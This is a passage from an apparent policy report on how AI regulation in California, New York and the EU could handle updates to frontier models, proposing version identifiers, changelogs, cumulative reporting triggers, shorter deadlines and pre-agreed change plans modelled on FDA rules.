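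Adding a threshold for inference compute would be hard because the same model may spend a fraction of a second on one request and hours on another, and customers often choose the limit themselves. A developer can also split a problem among a hundred copies of a model that each stay below the threshold. It would be more practical to make developers test models at the highest compute setting they offer and repeat the tests when they raise that setting considerably. The extra computing could be expensive for models that work for days, though the most informative tests would be needed only for a few dangerous abilities.

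### Version numbers and changelogs

A public version number would be the least burdensome of the remedies. The state laws require a transparency report to include a model's release date but not a version identifier. The EU Code requires a version number, a date and a changelog (a list of what has changed and why), but these describe the Model Report and go to the AI Office, so customers would not see them.

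Developers should attach an identifier to every answer their product gives, with one part for the weights and another for the tools, safeguards and computing limits. In the example, the weights part would change on day 190 and the other part on day 100. A researcher who had recorded the identifier in April could tell in September whether she was repeating a test on the same model. After an incident, investigators would know which system card to read.

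Developers already track versions internally, so reporting them would take little technical work. The changelog is harder because engineers adjust filters almost daily, and an entry such as "blocked a new way of disguising requests about toxins" could help an attacker who had kept an older copy of the prompt. The public entry could say only "safeguard updated", and developers could give the details to regulators. Competitors would also learn how often a developer changes its models, although they can already discover much of this by using the product.

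A changelog is useful because it shows how many changes the company thought too small to report, although it does not establish whether any of them is dangerous. If a company listed 14 updates in a year and published one transparency report, a journalist or an attorney general would learn the number of updates from the list and know what to ask about.

### Comparing each update with the last full report

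Suppose a company must file a report when an update raises a model's score on a cyber test by more than five points over the previous version. If ten successive updates each add three points, the score rises by 30 points in total and the company never has to report.

A cumulative trigger compares each update with the version in the last full report. The second update is six points above that version, so it needs a report and becomes the new baseline. The company would report after every second update, five times in all.

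The rule limits paperwork because each new report requires a further gain of more than five points. A total gain of 30 points can therefore produce at most five reports, however many updates the company ships. For example, a company that split this gain into 20 updates of 1.5 points would report after every fourth update and file five reports in total. Companies also gain nothing by dividing a large improvement into small ones.

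The baseline should reset after every report. If it stays fixed, as in Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.5, every new model eventually exceeds the standard, and the rule no longer distinguishes minor updates from major ones.

A model that scores 96% can't gain another five points, so developers would have to replace tests as models approached the maximum and run both the old and new tests on the last reported version. Random variation will also cause false alarms. If a company runs 20 tests on each update, and each test has an independent 2% chance of crossing the limit by luck, about one update in three will trigger an unnecessary report. Repeating any test that crosses the limit would prevent most of these reports.

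Scores also do not reflect changes that leave ability unaffected, so removing a filter may not change any score. A cumulative rule therefore needs a separate count of new tools, withdrawn safeguards and wider access, with a report due once the company has made, say, three such changes since its last report. Three is arbitrary, and some combinations would be trivial. In those cases, the developer could ask the regulator for an exemption, which is better than letting the developer decide alone.

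The Commission already has a numerical threshold for changes to a model, but it covers only changes made by another company. A business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) states that this test does not apply to the original developer. For the model in the example, the threshold is 10^26 operations. If one of the fifty firms used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the model further, it would take on a provider's duties for its modification, but the same training by the original developer would not create a new model.

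The difference is sensible because the original developer has continuing duties anyway, while the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high limit spares most businesses that adapt models from a provider's obligations. The one-third figure could still serve as an extra trigger for the original developer, which would have to update its report once its later training added up to a third of the original run. The developer could easily calculate this from records it already has. The figure would be a poor test on its own, because the tools added on day 100 need no training compute.

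### Shorter deadlines and interim reports

A fixed deadline guards against wrong decisions about what is material if it falls before the model is replaced. In the example, a 90-day limit would have required an updated report by 16 June (day 135). That report would have covered both the new tools and the distilled version, 55 days before the model was replaced.

The workload depends on how much testing the company has to repeat. If every report needed a new 20-day round of tests, quarterly reports would take up 80 of roughly 260 working days a year, compared with 40 for six-monthly reports. A quarterly report would take far less time if it only listed the changes since the last one, gave automated scores, and stated which longer tests were out of date. Regulators could keep the full assessment at six months and ask for the short version in between.

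If legislators reject a 90-day limit, they could at least require a closing account. When a company replaced a model, its report on the new model would list the changes made to the old one since the old one's last report. This would come too late to protect the old model's users, but it could still help users of the new model, which will often have the same tools and some of the same weaknesses. The list would take up a page or two if the company had kept a changelog.

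Interim reports address the opposite problem, where a change is ready before its full report. They work best when few people can use the model in the meantime. A company that has given fifty firms access can reasonably send the AI Office its main argument at once and the evidence three weeks later, but it should not release the model to everyone until it has sent the evidence. In the example, this condition would postpone general release by at most six days, from 2 April to 8 April, which is a reasonable delay to ensure that the regulator has the full report first.

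### Agreeing changes in advance

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that operators must anticipate which modifications will bring new obligations. Medical device manufacturers in the United States can go further and have some modifications authorised in advance. A company applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application.

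For example, a manufacturer of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The manufacturer would state in advance how it will choose the images and how many tumours the new version must find. It can ship the retrained software if it meets that standard. The plan does not cover a version that falls short, or using the software for a different disease.

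The AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider planned and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. There is no equivalent for general-purpose models. The Code's six-month outlook comes closest, but it does not bind the company.

In the invented case, the company could have attached a plan to its report on day 45. The plan might allow the company to add a web browser, the ability to run programs and up to ten times as much inference compute if the model met two conditions. Its cyber score would have to stay below a stated level with all three additions in use, and it would still have to refuse a stated share of dangerous requests. On day 100 the company would run the agreed tests and send a one-page notice with the results. If the model failed either test, the company would have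 to complete a full assessment before launch.

This would let companies know before building an upgrade whether it will need a new report, which they cannot know under the present rules. Regulators would get limits that are much easier to check than "material" or "substantial". The limits would also be set before the company had a finished upgrade waiting to ship.

The comparison with medical devices has limits, however, because a frontier model has thousands of uses, while a tumour detector has one purpose and its manufacturer can measure success. The changes that matter most in a frontier model are often gains nobody predicted. A plan suits new tools, higher computing limits, routers and distilled versions of an assessed model. It should not cover a new training run or large amounts of further training, because no one can list the resulting abilities beforehand.

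Someone also has to judge the plan. The FDA decides whether a device may be sold, so it can refuse one with a careless plan. None of the frontier AI rules in California, New York or the EU requires approval before release. Companies could file plans without approval, but a vague plan would then in effect let a company approve its own updates. The EU's AI Office is better placed to judge plans because it already receives the safety argument that would include the plan and can ask for changes.

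Preparing a plan would take staff time before the first release, when staff have the least to spare, and would reveal part of the company's product schedule to officials. The regulator would need enough engineers to challenge test limits within a few weeks, or the review would delay releases. Added tools would be a sensible first trial, because the Code already requires much of that testing and the changes are easy to describe. An upgrade that met the agreed limits could then go on sale as soon as the tests finished, without a new argument about whether it was material.
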